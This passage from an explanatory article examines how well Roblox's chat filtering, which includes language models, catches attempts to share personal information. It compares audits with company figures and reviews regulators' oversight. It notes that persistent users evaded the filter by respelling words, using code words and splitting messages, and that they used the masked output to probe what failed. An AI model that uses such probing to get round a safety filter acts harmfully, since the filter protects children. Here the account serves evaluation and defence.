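To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages by 94 users whose messages Roblox had filtered before. After a message was masked, these users often tried again with a different spelling, a code word or a message split over several lines. Like adaptive testers, they used the hash signs to see what had failed. The researchers deliberately chose people with many masked messages, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many users do this. But testing with a single attempt per message would have missed this pattern, which was common among persistent offenders.

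Kaushik and colleagues recommend catching split messages by judging a window of the conversation, and using this slower check only for people whose messages the filter has repeatedly masked. For altered spellings, they recommend approximate matching against updated word lists, which would leave the language models for harder cases such as grooming.

The recordings date from 2024 and 2025, before Roblox announced its layer of very large models in March 2026. The audit therefore cannot be used to check Roblox's report that the update cut the prevalence of missed attempts to share or request personal information by a factor of 20.

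That figure is hard to interpret without more detail. If prevalence means the share of all messages that are missed attempts, then

prevalence of missed attempts = share of messages that are attempts × miss rate.

If the share of attempts stayed the same, a twentyfold cut could mean the miss rate fell from 40% to 2%, or from 10% to 0.5%. But the share may have changed. In the same announcement, Roblox introduced automatic rephrasing of profanity and described in-game chat as open only to age-checked users in similar age groups and their trusted contacts. Changes to who can talk to whom could affect how often people ask for a phone number.

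Roblox also gave no false-positive rate. Blocking every number in chat would sharply reduce missed phone numbers, but it would also stop players from telling each other the score. The company says very large models often increase false positives, which makes the missing rate more important.

In November 2026, a Roblox manager said the platform can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English, according to The National's *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (2026). If that figure describes the updated system and was counted the same way, the earlier system would have missed about 40%. The manager also said that Roblox had turned off chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates and some other countries because it could not moderate Arabic well enough.

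### Weighing company figures against outside audits

Companies and outside auditors can each measure things that the other usually cannot. A company has the original messages and the score from every layer, and it can switch a layer off for some users. An auditor can choose difficult items and publish unflattering results, but typically sees only the final decision.

| Evidence | Same items with and without a layer | Equal false-flag rates | Adaptive tester | Live traffic |
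|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Yes, for single safeguards | No | Yes | No |
| Shukla and colleagues | Yes, on one collection | No | No | No, test messages on a live service |
| Kaushik and colleagues | No | No | Users adapted by themselves | Yes |
| Roblox's twentyfold cut | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

TikTok's live test of adding similarity search to its livestream classifier comes closer on the last point, but its main result was a fall in views of unwanted streams, and it didn't include a separate miss rate for altered streams. Meta's comparison of its AI systems with human reviewers didn't include one either.

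Company figures and audits can differ without either being wrong. If users made 100,000 attempts a day to share personal information and Roblox caught 98% of them, 2,000 would still get through, and an auditor would find plenty of examples. The company's percentage is the better guide to overall risk if its sample includes attempts that no layer flagged. The auditor's examples are more useful for showing which kinds of message get through.

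Even a proper experiment can give an ambiguous result. Roblox reports that warnings and time-outs reduced the number of filtered messages by 5% in 2025 tests. Users may have broken fewer rules, or they may have learned wordings that the filter does not catch. Penalties resulting from abuse reports also fell, by 6%, which favours the first explanation because those reports do not depend on the filter. But players may not report coded messages they do not understand. Checking a random sample of messages that the filter let through would help show which explanation is right.

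Outsiders could measure changes on Roblox by repeating the 2024–2025 recordings in the same games with the same software. Comparing confirmed violations per 10,000 messages would show whether less harmful chat now gets through, but not how much of any change came from the new layer, because the age checks and rephrasing also changed the chat. Only Roblox can separate those effects, by turning the layer on and off while keeping everything else the same.

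Regulators may be able to get more of this information. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found in tests that adult strangers could still contact children on Roblox, and in August 2026 it secured a court-enforceable agreement with the company, according to Reuters' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026). The tests covered contact between accounts rather than the text filter, but the agreement requires Roblox to submit its safety controls to an external audit, according to the security company Bitdefender. In April, eSafety had also ordered Roblox and other gaming services to explain how they protect children, and it expected to publish its findings before the end of the year. An auditor with access to the logs could ask for the miss rate and false-flag rate with the new layer on and off, separately for plain and altered messages in each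 language.
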